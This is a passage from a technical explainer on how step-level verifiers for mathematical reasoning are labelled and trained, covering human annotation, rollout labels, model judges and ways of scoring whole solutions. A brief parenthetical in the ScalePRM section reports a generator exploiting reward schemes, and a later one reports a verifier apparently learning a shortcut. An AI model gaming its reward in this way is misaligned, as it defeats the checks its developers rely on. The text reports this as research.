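This cut the share of solutions that ended correctly from 85.1% in the first phase to 13.2% in the second, bringing the overall share down to 14.2%. Even so, 73.1% of the labelled steps were correct, because a wrong solution can contain many good steps before its first mistake.

The share of correct steps would be even higher if each wrong solution contributed only one negative label. With almost 11 labels per solution, about 8% of labels would then be negative. The actual share of correct steps is lower partly because, in the second phase, labellers who reached a mistake also rated alternatives to that step. Neutral labels may also explain some of the difference, if the researchers counted only positive steps as correct.

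A dataset with this balance can't be used to estimate how often the generator makes mistakes. It is also a poor training set for an outcome verifier, because most of its solutions are wrong. Lightman and colleagues instead trained their outcome verifier on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem.

They estimate that selecting solutions this way makes labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient, but the estimate comes from a smaller simulation in which their large process verifier replaced human labellers. The researchers trained a small verifier on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more for each problem. Of the solutions they then selected for each problem, 80% were the most convincing ones with wrong answers, and 20% were the most convincing of the rest, right or wrong. The large verifier labelled the selected solutions, and the researchers trained new verifiers on datasets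 of different sizes. They got the figure of 2.6 by comparing the slopes of the best-fit lines for the results with and without selection.

The largest selected dataset, with 200 solutions per problem, fell slightly below the trend. Lightman and colleagues suspect that taking 200 of only 1,000 candidates left too little variety. As new labels came in, they also tried retraining the small verifier that selected the solutions, but the process was unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the resulting verifiers were no better. They had retrained between rounds throughout the second phase of human labelling, but a full-scale comparison with and without retraining would have cost too much. The simulation therefore supports selecting convincing wrong solutions but gives no evidence for repeated retraining.

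Later projects have used other signals to find informative cases. *GRACE* (2026), a dataset about whether reasoning stays faithful to a source text, ranked traces (written-out reasoning) partly by how much automated judges disagreed about them. One of two pairs of annotators then labelled every step of each selected trace, with the two members working independently. A fifth annotator settled disagreements after discussing them with both.

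### What counts as a step

In both early datasets, a step is a line of text. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned their generator to start a new line for each step so that a program could separate the steps. A line might contain one inference or several. If candidate B were written as a single line, it would get one negative label, and the verifier's training data would not show that the first two calculations were right.

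Longer proofs make this problem worse. *Hard2Verify* asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to tag the steps of their solutions to olympiad problems, and discarded responses that squeezed the argument into a few dense steps. The remaining 200 solutions had 1,860 steps, about nine each. Experts took 90 minutes on average to grade one solution, about ten minutes per step, and another 63 minutes to review it. OpenAI, by contrast, had told PRM800K labellers that a good step should take no more than about 30 seconds to verify.

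Some mistakes are omissions, which don't belong to any particular step. Suppose a solution to x² + x = 0 says that if x isn't 0, we can divide by x to get x = −1, and then gives −1 as the only answer. Every statement before the answer is true, but the solution never deals with x = 0. OpenAI told labellers to mark the final answer as negative in such cases. *Hard2Verify* has a similar rule for proofs. If the whole proof misses a case, annotators mark its last step as incorrect. If only an intermediate result misses one, they mark the step that states the result and every step that depends on it. When a proof claims that a second case follows "by a similar argument", they have to check that it does.

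An AI agent's step may include an action as well as reasoning. In *ToolComp* (2025), a benchmark of tasks that require several software tools, annotators judge the model's thought, the action it chooses and the input it gives to the tool at each step.

### Labels after the first error

Uesato and colleagues label everything after the first major mistake as incorrect, so their verifier learns to predict whether the solution so far is free of major mistakes. In PRM800K, the steps after the first mistake have no labels. The annotation tool Potato still supports labelling by first mistake. According to its documentation, *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, the annotator by default clicks on the first incorrect step and the program marks all earlier steps correct.

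*ProcessBench* (2024), a set of 3,400 expert-labelled solutions for testing verifiers, also labels only the first error. It added annotators to each solution until three agreed, up to five in total. The first three agreed on between 47.8% and 95.9% of solutions, depending on the group. The final set includes only solutions on which three annotators agreed, so it probably contains fewer disputed cases than generators produce in practice.

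*Hard2Verify* annotators judge every step, but they reject any step that depends on an earlier mistake. If a solution claims that 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8, they mark both steps incorrect, even though 3 + 5 is 8. A later step that doesn't use the mistake can still be correct. In a proof by cases, for example, an error in the first case needn't affect the argument for the second. Judging every step preserves information that the first-error rule discards, but annotators have to work out which steps depend on which.

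*ToolComp* has annotators rewrite each incorrect step before the model continues, so no labelled step inherits an earlier mistake. Uesato and colleagues had abandoned written corrections, but *ToolComp* relies on them to bring each task to a valid final answer. The drawback is that the later steps show how the model behaves after human help, which may differ from how it behaves after its own mistakes.

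### Reasoning that corrects itself

Reasoning models often make a mistake and later correct it. Suppose a model calculates that the kennel's dogs eat 20 kg a day, corrects this to 21 on rechecking the sum, and ends with the right answer, 147. Under the DeepMind rule, the labeller marks every step from the 20 onwards as incorrect, including the correction, while under OpenAI's rule the labeller would stop before reaching the correction.

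He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, changed the rules to handle such cases. Their dataset, DeltaBench, contains 1,236 traces from three reasoning models. A program splits each trace at blank lines. GPT-4 then groups the pieces into sections that each deal with one subtask, and any section with more than 50 pieces is divided again. The average trace has 4,418 tokens and 16 sections.

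Annotators judge whether each section tries a new strategy, whether it helps to reach the right answer and whether it contains an error. They also judge whether the model reflects on its earlier work in that section and, if so, whether the reflection is correct. For every section with an error, not only the first, they record where in the section the error first occurs, explain it and write a correction. In the kennel example, the section that gives 20 kg would be wrong, but a later section that corrects it could be labelled correct and useful.

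Separate labels for correctness and usefulness also avoid the confusion over "neutral". He and colleagues found that 27% of the reasoning in DeltaBench's traces was redundant. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) classed 73.0% of steps (3,177) as irrelevant or repetitive and 1,178 as informative, using a different model, Qwen3-8B, on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The two figures aren't directly comparable. DeltaBench's figure is based on sections, which can be useful overall even if they contain several repetitive steps, and its traces were selected because automated checks had judged them likely to contain errors.

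He et al. assigned three annotators and two reviewers to each trace, and five more people made spot checks across the dataset. They paid about $15 per trace, or just under a dollar per section.

One way to reduce the work is to have people correct pre-filled labels. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) used this method for reasoning traces, after several rounds of training and a pilot in which every discrepancy was discussed. This let reviewers concentrate on the complex steps, but a reviewer may accept a plausible label that they wouldn't have chosen themselves. In *Annotrace* (2026), a tool for labelling the steps of AI agents, a model reads a sample of traces and proposes a labelling scheme. When a user wanted to find the step that caused a wrong answer, the model proposed asking whether each step was correct, with the options "Yes", "No" and "Irrelevant". The user can edit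 the proposal before labelling begins.

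## Labelling reasoning steps automatically

Paying people to label reasoning steps is expensive, and a dataset like PRM800K covers only the problems and solutions they have labelled. Since late 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to label steps instead. The most common method tests whether a model can still reach the right answer from a given step, which is not quite the same as testing whether the step is correct.

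### Labels from rollouts

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) define a good step as one with the potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, they cut the solution off after it and have another model, the *completer*, write several endings, called rollouts. A program compares each rollout's final answer with the reference answer. The step's *soft label* is the share of rollouts that reach the reference answer. Its *hard label* is 1 if at least one rollout does and 0 otherwise.

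Candidate B for the kennel problem begins "A shepherd eats 5 × 7 = 35 kg a week". If the completer writes eight endings from there, and three of them include all the dogs and reach 147, the step's soft label is 3/8 and its hard label is 1. After B's last step, which gives the total as 56 kg, the completer will probably answer 56 every time, which would make both labels 0.

For each training problem in GSM8K and MATH, Wang, Li and colleagues sampled 15 solutions from each of two models and removed the duplicates. A 7-billion-parameter completer then generated eight rollouts from every step. This produced about 170,000 labelled solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. The method needs no human annotators, but it does need a reference answer for every problem.

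To check the labels, the researchers annotated 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four rollouts per step, the hard labels matched theirs 86% of the time. An older approach, which compares each step with the reference solutions, reached at most 75.6%. GSM8K problems are easy, and a sample of 160 steps leaves a margin of error of about five points.

The hard labels became less accurate when the researchers used more than four rollouts, which they attributed to false positives. They also found that larger completers gave better labels, as did completers whose training data had included the questions being labelled. Having trained on a question should help a completer finish a correct partial solution, but it may also help the completer reach the right answer after a wrong step.

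### Searching for the first error

At eight rollouts per step, a 16-step solution needs 128 rollouts, and each may be long. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this number with a binary search for the first error. Its method, OmegaPRM, cuts a wrong solution in the middle and samples rollouts from there. If any succeeds, it treats the first half as correct and searches the second half; otherwise, it searches the first half. A 16-step solution then needs four checks, or 32 rollouts. For *M* steps and *k* rollouts per check, the number of rollouts grows with *k* log *M* instead of *kM*.

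OmegaPRM also stores its rollouts in a tree and starts new searches from them. It favours rollouts that end in a wrong answer but branch off from a point where most others succeeded. This automatically selects solutions similar to the "convincing wrong-answer" ones that OpenAI's labellers read. With the same amount of computation, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from labelling every step. Luo and colleagues trained their verifier on a random 1.5 million of the OmegaPRM labels.

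The search relies on every check being right. If the completer happens to repair an early mistake and reach the correct answer from the midpoint, the search moves to the second half and never goes back. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a refinement that needs even fewer checks because it chooses the first cut based on the problem's difficulty instead of always starting in the middle.

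### What the noise looks like

Suppose that the completer reaches the right answer from a given point with probability *p*. If it writes *n* independent rollouts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^n, the same formula as for coverage. This is also the chance that the step gets a hard label of "correct":

| Chance that one rollout succeeds | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts |
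|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 30% | 76% | 94% | over 99% |

If the completer recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, at least one of eight rollouts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9^8, so the step is marked correct 57% of the time. In a hard problem, the completer may also succeed only 10% of the time from a correct step. All eight rollouts then fail with probability 0.9^8, so the correct step is marked wrong 43% of the time.

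More rollouts reduce the second kind of mistake but increase the first. With 16 rollouts, the correct step is marked wrong only 19% of the time, but the wrong step is marked correct 81% of the time. This fits the drop in accuracy that Wang, Li and colleagues saw beyond four rollouts. Soft labels can't distinguish the two steps either, because with enough rollouts both get a label close to 0.1.

Labelling errors also build up over a solution. Suppose the completer has a 30% chance of success from each of the first five steps of a correct solution. The chance of eight failures in a row is only 6% at any given step, but the chance of this happening at one or more of the five steps is about 26%. If it does, the solution will appear to contain an error.

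Some wrong steps pass no matter how many rollouts are run. Candidate C starts by multiplying 3 shepherds by 7 days and concludes that the dogs eat 21 kg a day. A completer that uses this figure will multiply it by 7 and get 147, the right answer, so the step could easily get a soft label of 1 even though it makes no sense.

Rollouts estimate the value of a partial solution under one particular completer. They don't measure whether a step is correct. A token-level outcome verifier also learns to predict value, but usually from a single ending per partial solution. Rollouts provide several endings, which takes much more compute.

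*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured this noise by running four completers on the solutions in ProcessBench and comparing the results with the human labels. Rollouts put the first error too early mostly on problems that the completer rarely solved, as one would expect if it kept failing after correct steps. A strong Qwen model put errors too late mainly on problems that it usually solved, because it could repair the mistake and still reach the answer. A weaker Llama model's late placements were spread more evenly across problems. On problems that they usually solved, the completers generally placed the error near the right step but tended to be slightly late.

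### Rollouts, a model judge and human labels compared

A second way to produce labels is to ask a capable language model whether each step is correct. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team compared this method with rollouts and human labels. They began the work after their own rollout-trained verifiers had disappointed them.

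They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct separately on four sets of labels. Two sets came from rollouts. One was the public Math-Shepherd data, and the other was a newer set of their own, made with stronger models and eight rollouts per step. For the third set, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged every step of the solutions in their own rollout set. The fourth was PRM800K.

They tested each verifier in two ways. In best-of-8, the verifier chose one of eight solutions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated for each problem in seven mathematics benchmarks. On ProcessBench, it had to identify the first wrong step in each solution or indicate that there was none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without them.

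| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| *Majority vote, no verifier* | – | 66.2 | – |

None of the verifiers beat majority vote. The three main sources of labels ranked in opposite orders on ProcessBench, which tests error detection, and in best-of-8, which tests answer selection. Human labels gave by far the best error detection with the least data, while the Qwen team's rollouts gave the best answer selection.

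Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to what each test rewards. Best-of-8 counts only the final answer, which is what a verifier trained on rollouts learns to predict. Marking down a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning does not improve a verifier's best-of-8 result and may lower it. This explanation is plausible, but the best-of-8 differences are weak evidence for it. The three main sources differ by at most one percentage point, and about two thirds of the gap between rollouts and human labels comes from a single benchmark, Minerva Math. The researchers also scored each solution by multiplying its step scores, which suits judgements of correctness better than estimates of value.

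The ProcessBench gap is much larger and depends on how hard the problems are. On GSM8K, the verifier trained on the Qwen team's rollout labels had the highest F1, at 74.0, compared with 68.2 for human labels and 60.9 for the model judge's labels. On Omni-MATH, which has olympiad-level problems, the rollout-trained verifier had the lowest F1, at 19.8, compared with 36.1 for the judge's labels and 44.3 for human labels. The human labels came from PRM800K, which contains only MATH problems, so the verifier trained on them did well on problems harder than those in its training data.

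The two automatic methods also fail differently. On OlympiadBench, another set of difficult problems, the verifier trained on the Qwen team's rollouts accepted only 41% of the fully correct solutions. One would expect this if the completer often failed after correct steps and the verifier learned to reject them. The verifier trained on the judge's labels accepted 97% of the correct solutions but located the error in only 25% of the others. But rollouts don't always make a verifier too strict. The verifier trained on Math-Shepherd, whose labels also come from rollouts, accepted 94% of the correct solutions and located just 7% of the errors.

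The Qwen team's rollout labels and the judge's labels cover the same problems and solutions. The human-labelled PRM800K differs from both in its problems, the model that generated its solutions, and how OpenAI chose which solutions to label, so its advantage may not come entirely from human labelling.

### Keeping the labels that agree

Since the two automatic methods make different mistakes, Zhang and colleagues combined them. Their method, *consensus filtering*, keeps a solution only if the rollouts and the model judge place the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 samples passed this filter. A verifier trained on those samples did far better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Best-of-8 accuracy barely changed.

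Agreement between the judge and the rollouts is good evidence because the two methods use different information. The judge reads the step, while the rollouts test whether continuing from it leads to the reference answer, so the two are unlikely to pick out the same wrong step by accident. However, the filter probably discards many of the subtle errors and difficult correct steps from which a verifier could learn the most.

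The team then scaled the method up, training verifiers with 7 and 72 billion parameters. These reached 73.5 and 78.3 F1 on ProcessBench, and both beat majority vote in best-of-8. Ding and colleagues object that this sort of method essentially distils a large model's ability to find errors into a smaller one. Distillation can't be the whole explanation, because the 72-billion-parameter judge that helped label the data scores only 61.2 when prompted to do ProcessBench itself. The reference answers must also contribute something through the rollouts.

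Filtering also affects the choice between hard and soft labels. Earlier results were mixed. Wang, Li and colleagues found no substantial difference between verifiers trained on each, while Luo and colleagues found that soft labels gave 70.1% accuracy at classifying steps, against 63.3% for hard labels. Zhang and colleagues saw little difference on 3 million unfiltered samples, but hard labels did substantially better on the 1.5 million left after filtering. They argue that soft labels penalise good steps. For example, a correct step in a difficult problem might get a label of 0.4, which makes it harder to distinguish from an incorrect step. Noise in the unfiltered data may have hidden this drawback.

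They also tried stricter rules for hard labels, such as requiring several of the eight rollouts to succeed. Each increase in the threshold made the verifier worse on both tests. By the calculation above, if two successes are required, a wrong step with a 10% chance of recovery passes only 19% of the time instead of 57%, but a correct step with the same chance of leading to a right answer fails 81% of the time instead of 43%.

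### Cleaning up rollouts without a judge

Ding and colleagues wanted to reduce the noise without help from a larger model. Their method, SCAN, uses the completer's solve rate on each problem to estimate how reliable the completer's labels are. In the basic version, the same 1.5-billion-parameter model writes the solutions and completes them.

The model first writes 64 or 128 solutions to each of the 7,500 MATH training problems. On problems the model usually solves, SCAN treats every step as correct in solutions with right answers, and samples rollouts only for solutions with wrong answers. This saves most of the computation, since the rollouts for a ten-step solution would take 80 completions. Ding and colleagues estimate that SCAN uses 6% of the usual inference computation.

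SCAN then adjusts the labels near the apparent error, because the completer tends to place errors too late. For the two steps before the first one from which every rollout fails, it replaces the hard label with

min(*c* / *s*, 1),

where *c* is the share of rollouts that succeed from that step and *s* is the solve rate on the whole problem. Suppose the completer solves a problem 75% of the time from scratch, but only three of eight rollouts succeed after step 4, and none after step 5. An ordinary hard label would mark step 4 as fully correct. SCAN gives it 0.375 / 0.75 = 0.5, which reflects that the chance of success has already halved and the mistake may have come earlier than step 5. Dividing by the solve rate also makes labels from weak and strong completers more comparable.

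Starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model as Zhang and colleagues, SCAN reached 56.8 F1 on ProcessBench with 101,000 samples, and 59.1 with 197,000 samples from three completers. Training on the human labels in PRM800K gave 56.5. The lead over human labels comes mainly from GSM8K, where the larger SCAN dataset gave 80.9 and the human labels gave 68.2. SCAN reduces the noise in automatic labels, but its verifier is still weak on hard problems. On OlympiadBench it scored 45.9, compared with 50.7 for the human labels, and recognised fewer than half of the correct solutions.

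Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FreePRM*, drop rollouts altogether and copy the final-answer label to every step, much as Cobbe and colleagues did for every token. FreePRM adds a way for the verifier to ignore doubtful labels. For each step, the verifier divides its probability among "right", "wrong" and a third option, the *buffer*. If the copied label is "incorrect", the loss is

−ln(*p*_wrong + β *p*_buffer),

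so a verifier that suspects the label is mistaken can put probability on the buffer instead of on "wrong". If β were always 1, the verifier could avoid any loss by putting everything in the buffer. FreePRM therefore sets β at random to 0 or 1, with *p*_buffer as the chance of a 1. It removes the buffer at the last step, where the final-answer label is most trustworthy, and gives that step extra weight.

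On the Math-Shepherd solutions, FreePRM reached 53.0 F1, compared with 28.9 for a verifier trained on the rollout labels for the same data. FreePRM's labels took almost no compute, while the rollout labels took eight rollouts per step. Most of the improvement seems to come from giving the last step extra weight. With a fifth of the data, F1 was 28.5 without the random factor or the extra weight, 34.3 with the random factor, and 49.1 when the last step also counted three times as much. The results are erratic, however. F1 fell to 41.7 with two fifths of the data before rising to 53.0 with all of it, so differences of a few points between such methods may mean little.

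### Labels without reference answers

Every method so far except the plain model judge needs a reference answer for each problem. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reference answer with repeated checking. A 14-billion-parameter model writes eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and Qwen3-32B checks every solution 16 times. The majority judgement on each step becomes its label. For each solution, the researchers then pick one written verification that agrees with the majority on every step, and train a generative verifier on the selected verifications.

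The resulting verifier, also with 14 billion parameters, reached 67.5 F1 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 when trained on a single check per solution. Giving Qwen3-32B the reference answer during checking led to a score of 66.4, 1.1 points lower than voting without it. Rahman and colleagues think the answer anchors the checker, which then approves flawed steps that lead to the right result and rejects sound steps that precede a wrong one. The difference is small, but it at least suggests that voting can make up for a missing reference answer.

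The researchers also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed with the majority vote of 16 checks on 89% of steps and with a single check on 76%. If the checks made independent mistakes at the same rate on every step, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. The shortfall indicates that the checker often repeats the same mistake on a step, which voting cannot correct.

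One might suspect that the larger checker simply passed on its skill. To test this, Rahman and colleagues repeated the procedure with a 14-billion-parameter checker, the same size as the generator and the verifier. Voting still improved the result, from 61.8 to 65.1. (When they later used their verifiers to reward a generator, it found ways to exploit some of the reward schemes.)

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, don't ask for written judgements at all. They insert a plus sign after each step they suppose to be correct and a minus sign after the supposed first error, then read off the probability that a language model gives to each sign. For a first error at step *j*, the score is

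S(*j*) = ln *p*ⱼ⁻ + Σ ln *p*ₜ⁺, summed over the steps *t* before *j*.

If no step is wrong, the score is the sum of the plus terms for all the steps. Suppose the model's probabilities of a plus for candidate B's three steps are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. An error at step 3 then has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.43, compared with 0.29 for no error, 0.18 for an error at step 2 and 0.10 for one at step 1. The highest score is for an error at step 3, which is correct.

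Gadetsky and colleagues also use a model as a judge, but their new step is to score many solutions together in one long text. The marks on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones, so a set of marks scores well if it is consistent across the batch. The verifier is trained by reinforcement learning to propose first-error positions with a high joint score. The score can also be high when every solution is marked as having its first error at the same position, wherever the real errors are, so the researchers had to add a correction.

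The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the PRM800K solutions without the labels. The resulting verifier reached an F1 of 58.3 on GSM8K and 39.8 on Omni-MATH, compared with 49.8 and 26.6 for the same model used as a judge on one solution at a time. In best-of-8 selection on three benchmarks, it scored 60.1%, while an otherwise identical verifier trained on the human labels scored 60.0%. This similarity is little evidence about error detection, since all the supervised verifiers in the comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. The researchers acknowledge that their verifier may be worse than the best supervised ones at locating errors. It also benefits indirectly from human labelling, because OpenAI used a verifier trained on human labels to choose many of the PRM800K solutions.

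### Step judgements as a by-product

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, return to final-answer labels but use them differently. They noticed that when a language model has to decide whether a solution is right, it often checks the steps first. In one example, a solution evaluates 0 raised to an enormous power as 1, citing the rule that a positive number raised to the power 0 equals 1. A small Qwen model rejected the solution, writing that the rule didn't apply because 0 was the base, not the exponent.

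Their method, TIPS, reinforces this habit. The verifier reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step and gives a verdict on the final answer. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the final-answer label and 0 otherwise. The step labels don't directly affect the reward, but if careful checking leads to better verdicts, reinforcement learning will favour it, and the step labels should improve too.

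Fan and colleagues support this with a bound from information theory. Let *D* be the true final-answer label, *Y* the true step labels, *Z* the reasoning that the verifier writes, and *R* what the verifier has already encoded about the solution before it starts to write. If the verdict is wrong with probability *e*, then

I(*Z*; *Y* | *R*) ≥ H(*D* | *R*) − H(*e*) − H(*D* | *Y*, *R*).

The left side is how much the written reasoning reveals about which steps are correct. It must be large when the verifier can't predict before reasoning whether the answer is right, its verdicts are accurate, and knowing which steps are correct nearly determines whether the answer is right. If the three terms on the right are 0.9 bits, 0.47 bits (a 10% error rate) and 0.1 bits, the reasoning must carry at least 0.9 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.33 bits of information about the steps. The bound doesn't guarantee that the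 verifier's step labels are accurate. It also weakens where faulty reasoning often reaches a right answer, because knowing which steps are correct then gives less information about the outcome.

With only 3,200 labelled solutions, TIPS raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 63.8 to 77.7 F1 on ProcessBench. A "thinking" version of the model, which writes longer reasoning, rose from 60.3 to 85.2. It outscored every other trained verifier in the comparison, as well as GPT-5.4-Instruct (79.4) and Claude-4.7-Opus (79.3) as prompted judges, but OpenAI's older o1-mini scored 87.9. When Fan and colleagues applied SCAN to the first model, it scored 61.7, lower than it had as a prompted judge before any training.

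The written reasoning appears to be essential. When the verifier printed its labels directly, training improved F1 by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 with reasoning, and made its verdicts on final answers less accurate. Training also helped much less with selecting an answer. In best-of-8, it raised the thinking model's score from 72.8% as an untrained judge to 73.3%.

TIPS can fail when the starting model doesn't usually check step by step. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly became better at predicting whether the answer was right, but its F1 on ProcessBench peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suspect that it had found a shortcut to the verdict. A version of the same model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 improved on both measures and kept its gains. They suggest stopping training when the accuracy of the verdicts levels off and the responses start getting shorter. This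 rule requires no step labels.

The method also worked less well on AI agents' tasks, such as searching for information or using software tools. For three Qwen3 models, accuracy at finding the first wrong step rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points on average, and one of them got worse on a question-answering benchmark. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action or gathered too little evidence, and then there may be no clearly wrong step for the verifier to find.

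## Training on step labels and scoring a whole solution

Most process verifiers are trained to predict each step's label, whether the labels come from people, rollouts or a model judge. To rank whole solutions, developers have to combine the step predictions into a single score.

### One prediction per step

Take a solution with *T* steps. Let *c*ₜ be 1 if the label says that step *t* is correct and 0 if it says the step is wrong, and let *p*ₜ be the verifier's probability that the step is correct. The usual loss is the cross-entropy

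L = −(1/*T*) Σₜ [ *c*ₜ ln *p*ₜ + (1 − *c*ₜ) ln(1 − *p*ₜ) ], summed over t = 1, …, T.

Candidate B for the kennel problem has two correct calculations followed by a total that leaves out three dogs, so its step labels are 1, 1 and 0. If the verifier predicts 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the loss is −(ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.6)/3 ≈ 0.28. If every step instead took B's final-answer label of 0, the same predictions would give a loss of 1.47, mostly because of the high predictions for the two correct calculations.

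The label can also be a fraction, so this loss works with both the hard and soft labels in *Math-Shepherd*. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) still uses the loss with either kind of label.

Lightman and colleagues read the prediction for each step after the step's last token. A language model's output at any position depends only on the text up to that position, so the prediction for B's second step can't use the third. One pass over the finished solution therefore gives all the step scores. Their verifier predicts a single token that stands for "positive", "negative" or "neutral", so they could train it like any other language model, without adding a scalar head. They needed low learning rates because predicting labels is very different from predicting ordinary text.

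Developers usually drop the labels after the first error. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), for example, GPT-4.1 finds the first wrong step. The steps before it get a label of 1, the wrong step gets 0, and the loss ignores everything later. Developers drop the later labels partly because they are often missing or unreliable, and partly because dropping them gives *p*ₜ a clear meaning. The verifier trains on step *t* only when all the earlier steps were right, so *p*ₜ estimates the chance that step *t* is right *given* that the earlier ones are.

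If the labels mark every step after the first mistake as wrong, as those of Uesato and colleagues do, *p*ₜ instead estimates the chance that the solution contains no mistakes up to and including step *t*.

### Product, minimum or last step

Lightman and colleagues score a solution by the probability that every step is correct, which they compute as the product of the step scores. For a verifier trained only up to the first error, this is the chain rule of probability:

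P(all steps correct) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_T.

Multiplying the step scores gives candidate B 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.29. If a verifier is trained to predict whether anything has gone wrong so far, the last step's score is already the probability that the whole solution is correct, and multiplying would count the same possible errors several times. The third common choice is the minimum, which uses the lowest step score. For B, the minimum and the last step both give 0.4.

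Lightman and colleagues compared the product with the minimum, and also tried counting "neutral" as positive or as negative. Each time, the verifier chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The table shows the share of problems solved:

| | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The best and worst results are four problems apart, so this is no real evidence for any of the four.

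The product has a known bias against long solutions. If a verifier gives every step 0.98, a ten-step solution scores 0.98^10 = 0.82 and a thirty-step solution scores 0.98^30 = 0.55, while the minimum is 0.98 for both. A ten-step solution with nine steps at 0.98 and one doubtful step at 0.7 scores 0.58, so the product ranks it above the thirty-step solution with no doubtful steps. Splitting the same argument into more lines can also lower its score.

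Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the 0.98 is accurate. If one such step in fifty is wrong, a thirty-step solution has only a 55% chance of being free of errors and should score lower. If the verifier never scores a step above 0.98, even one like 3 × 5 = 15, the product penalises length for no reason. The minimum, by contrast, ignores the number of doubtful steps. It ranks a solution with five steps at 0.72 above one with a single step at 0.7, even when every other step in both scores 1 and the products are 0.19 and 0.7.

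The method for combining step scores currently tends to depend on the type of verifier. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for verifiers that classify steps as right or wrong, and the minimum for three others that output real-valued scores. The product makes little sense when scores can be negative, because two negative scores multiply to a positive number. The best method is still unsettled, and *StrictPRMBench* (2026) is a benchmark specifically for auditing how developers combine step scores.

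### Ranking the steps

The cross-entropy loss has a separate term for each step and none that compares steps. In *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, Li and Li (2024) argue that this wastes information, because the values of a solution's steps should follow a predictable order.

Suppose a generator has written a correct partial solution, and its next step will be correct with probability 0.9. It then reaches the right answer with probability 0.8 if the step is correct and 0.1 if it is wrong. The value before the step, meaning the probability of reaching the right answer, is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A correct step raises the value a little, to 0.8, because it removes one opportunity to go wrong, while a wrong step lowers it much more, to 0.1.

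Li and Li prove that under an ideal generator, values rise with each correct step and fall with each wrong one, with a large gap between the values of correct and wrong steps. They assume that a correct partial solution is much more likely to continue correctly than incorrectly, and that the right answer is easier to reach from a correct partial solution than from a wrong one. To test this, they had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct complete 256 solutions 32 times from every step. It generally succeeded more than half the time after correct steps and less than 15% of the time after wrong ones.

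Their verifier, PQM, gives each step a score *Q*, the value converted from a probability to a scale without limits. For each correct step *t*, the loss is

−ln [ exp(*Q*ₜ) / ( Σ exp(*Q*ₛ) + Σ exp(*Q*_w + ζ) ) ],

where *s* runs over the correct steps up to and including *t*, and *w* runs over the wrong steps. The loss is small when *Q*ₜ is higher than the scores of earlier correct steps and much higher than those of wrong steps. The margin ζ sets how much higher. If ζ is 4, a wrong step that scores 4 points below a correct one still counts as level with it.

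One of their examples is a solution to x = √(11 − 2x) + 4. The first three steps are correct and arrive at x² − 8x + 16 = 11 − 2x. The fourth subtracts 11 from both sides but loses a minus sign, leaving 2x on the right instead of −2x. At this step, an ordinary step classifier's score falls from 0.85 to 0.63, which is still above one half. PQM's score, converted back to a probability, falls from 0.48 to 0.004.

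Li and Li trained PQM and a cross-entropy verifier on the *Math-Shepherd* data and scored each solution by its lowest step score. Choosing among 128 solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, PQM picked a correct solution for 51.4% of 500 MATH problems and the cross-entropy verifier for 39.8%. This 11.6-point gain is the largest in their results. With eight candidates, the gain was 4 points.

The result also depends on the margin. The 51.4% came from a margin of 2, but that margin did slightly worse than cross-entropy on 128 solutions from either of two smaller generators. A margin of 4 beat cross-entropy with all three generators, but only by 2 to 3 points with the smaller two. PQM seems to improve on cross-entropy, though the typical gain is closer to 3 points than 12.

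Li and Li also tried a version of the loss that ranks the wrong steps among themselves, as their theorem implies it should. It did worse than the simpler loss in most of their comparisons. With a margin of 4 and 128 candidates from one of the smaller generators, it solved 40.2% of problems, compared with 44.6%. They attribute this to the labels, because *Math-Shepherd* marks every step after the first error as wrong without checking it. This is some evidence for leaving out the labels on those later steps.

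### Modelling the first wrong step

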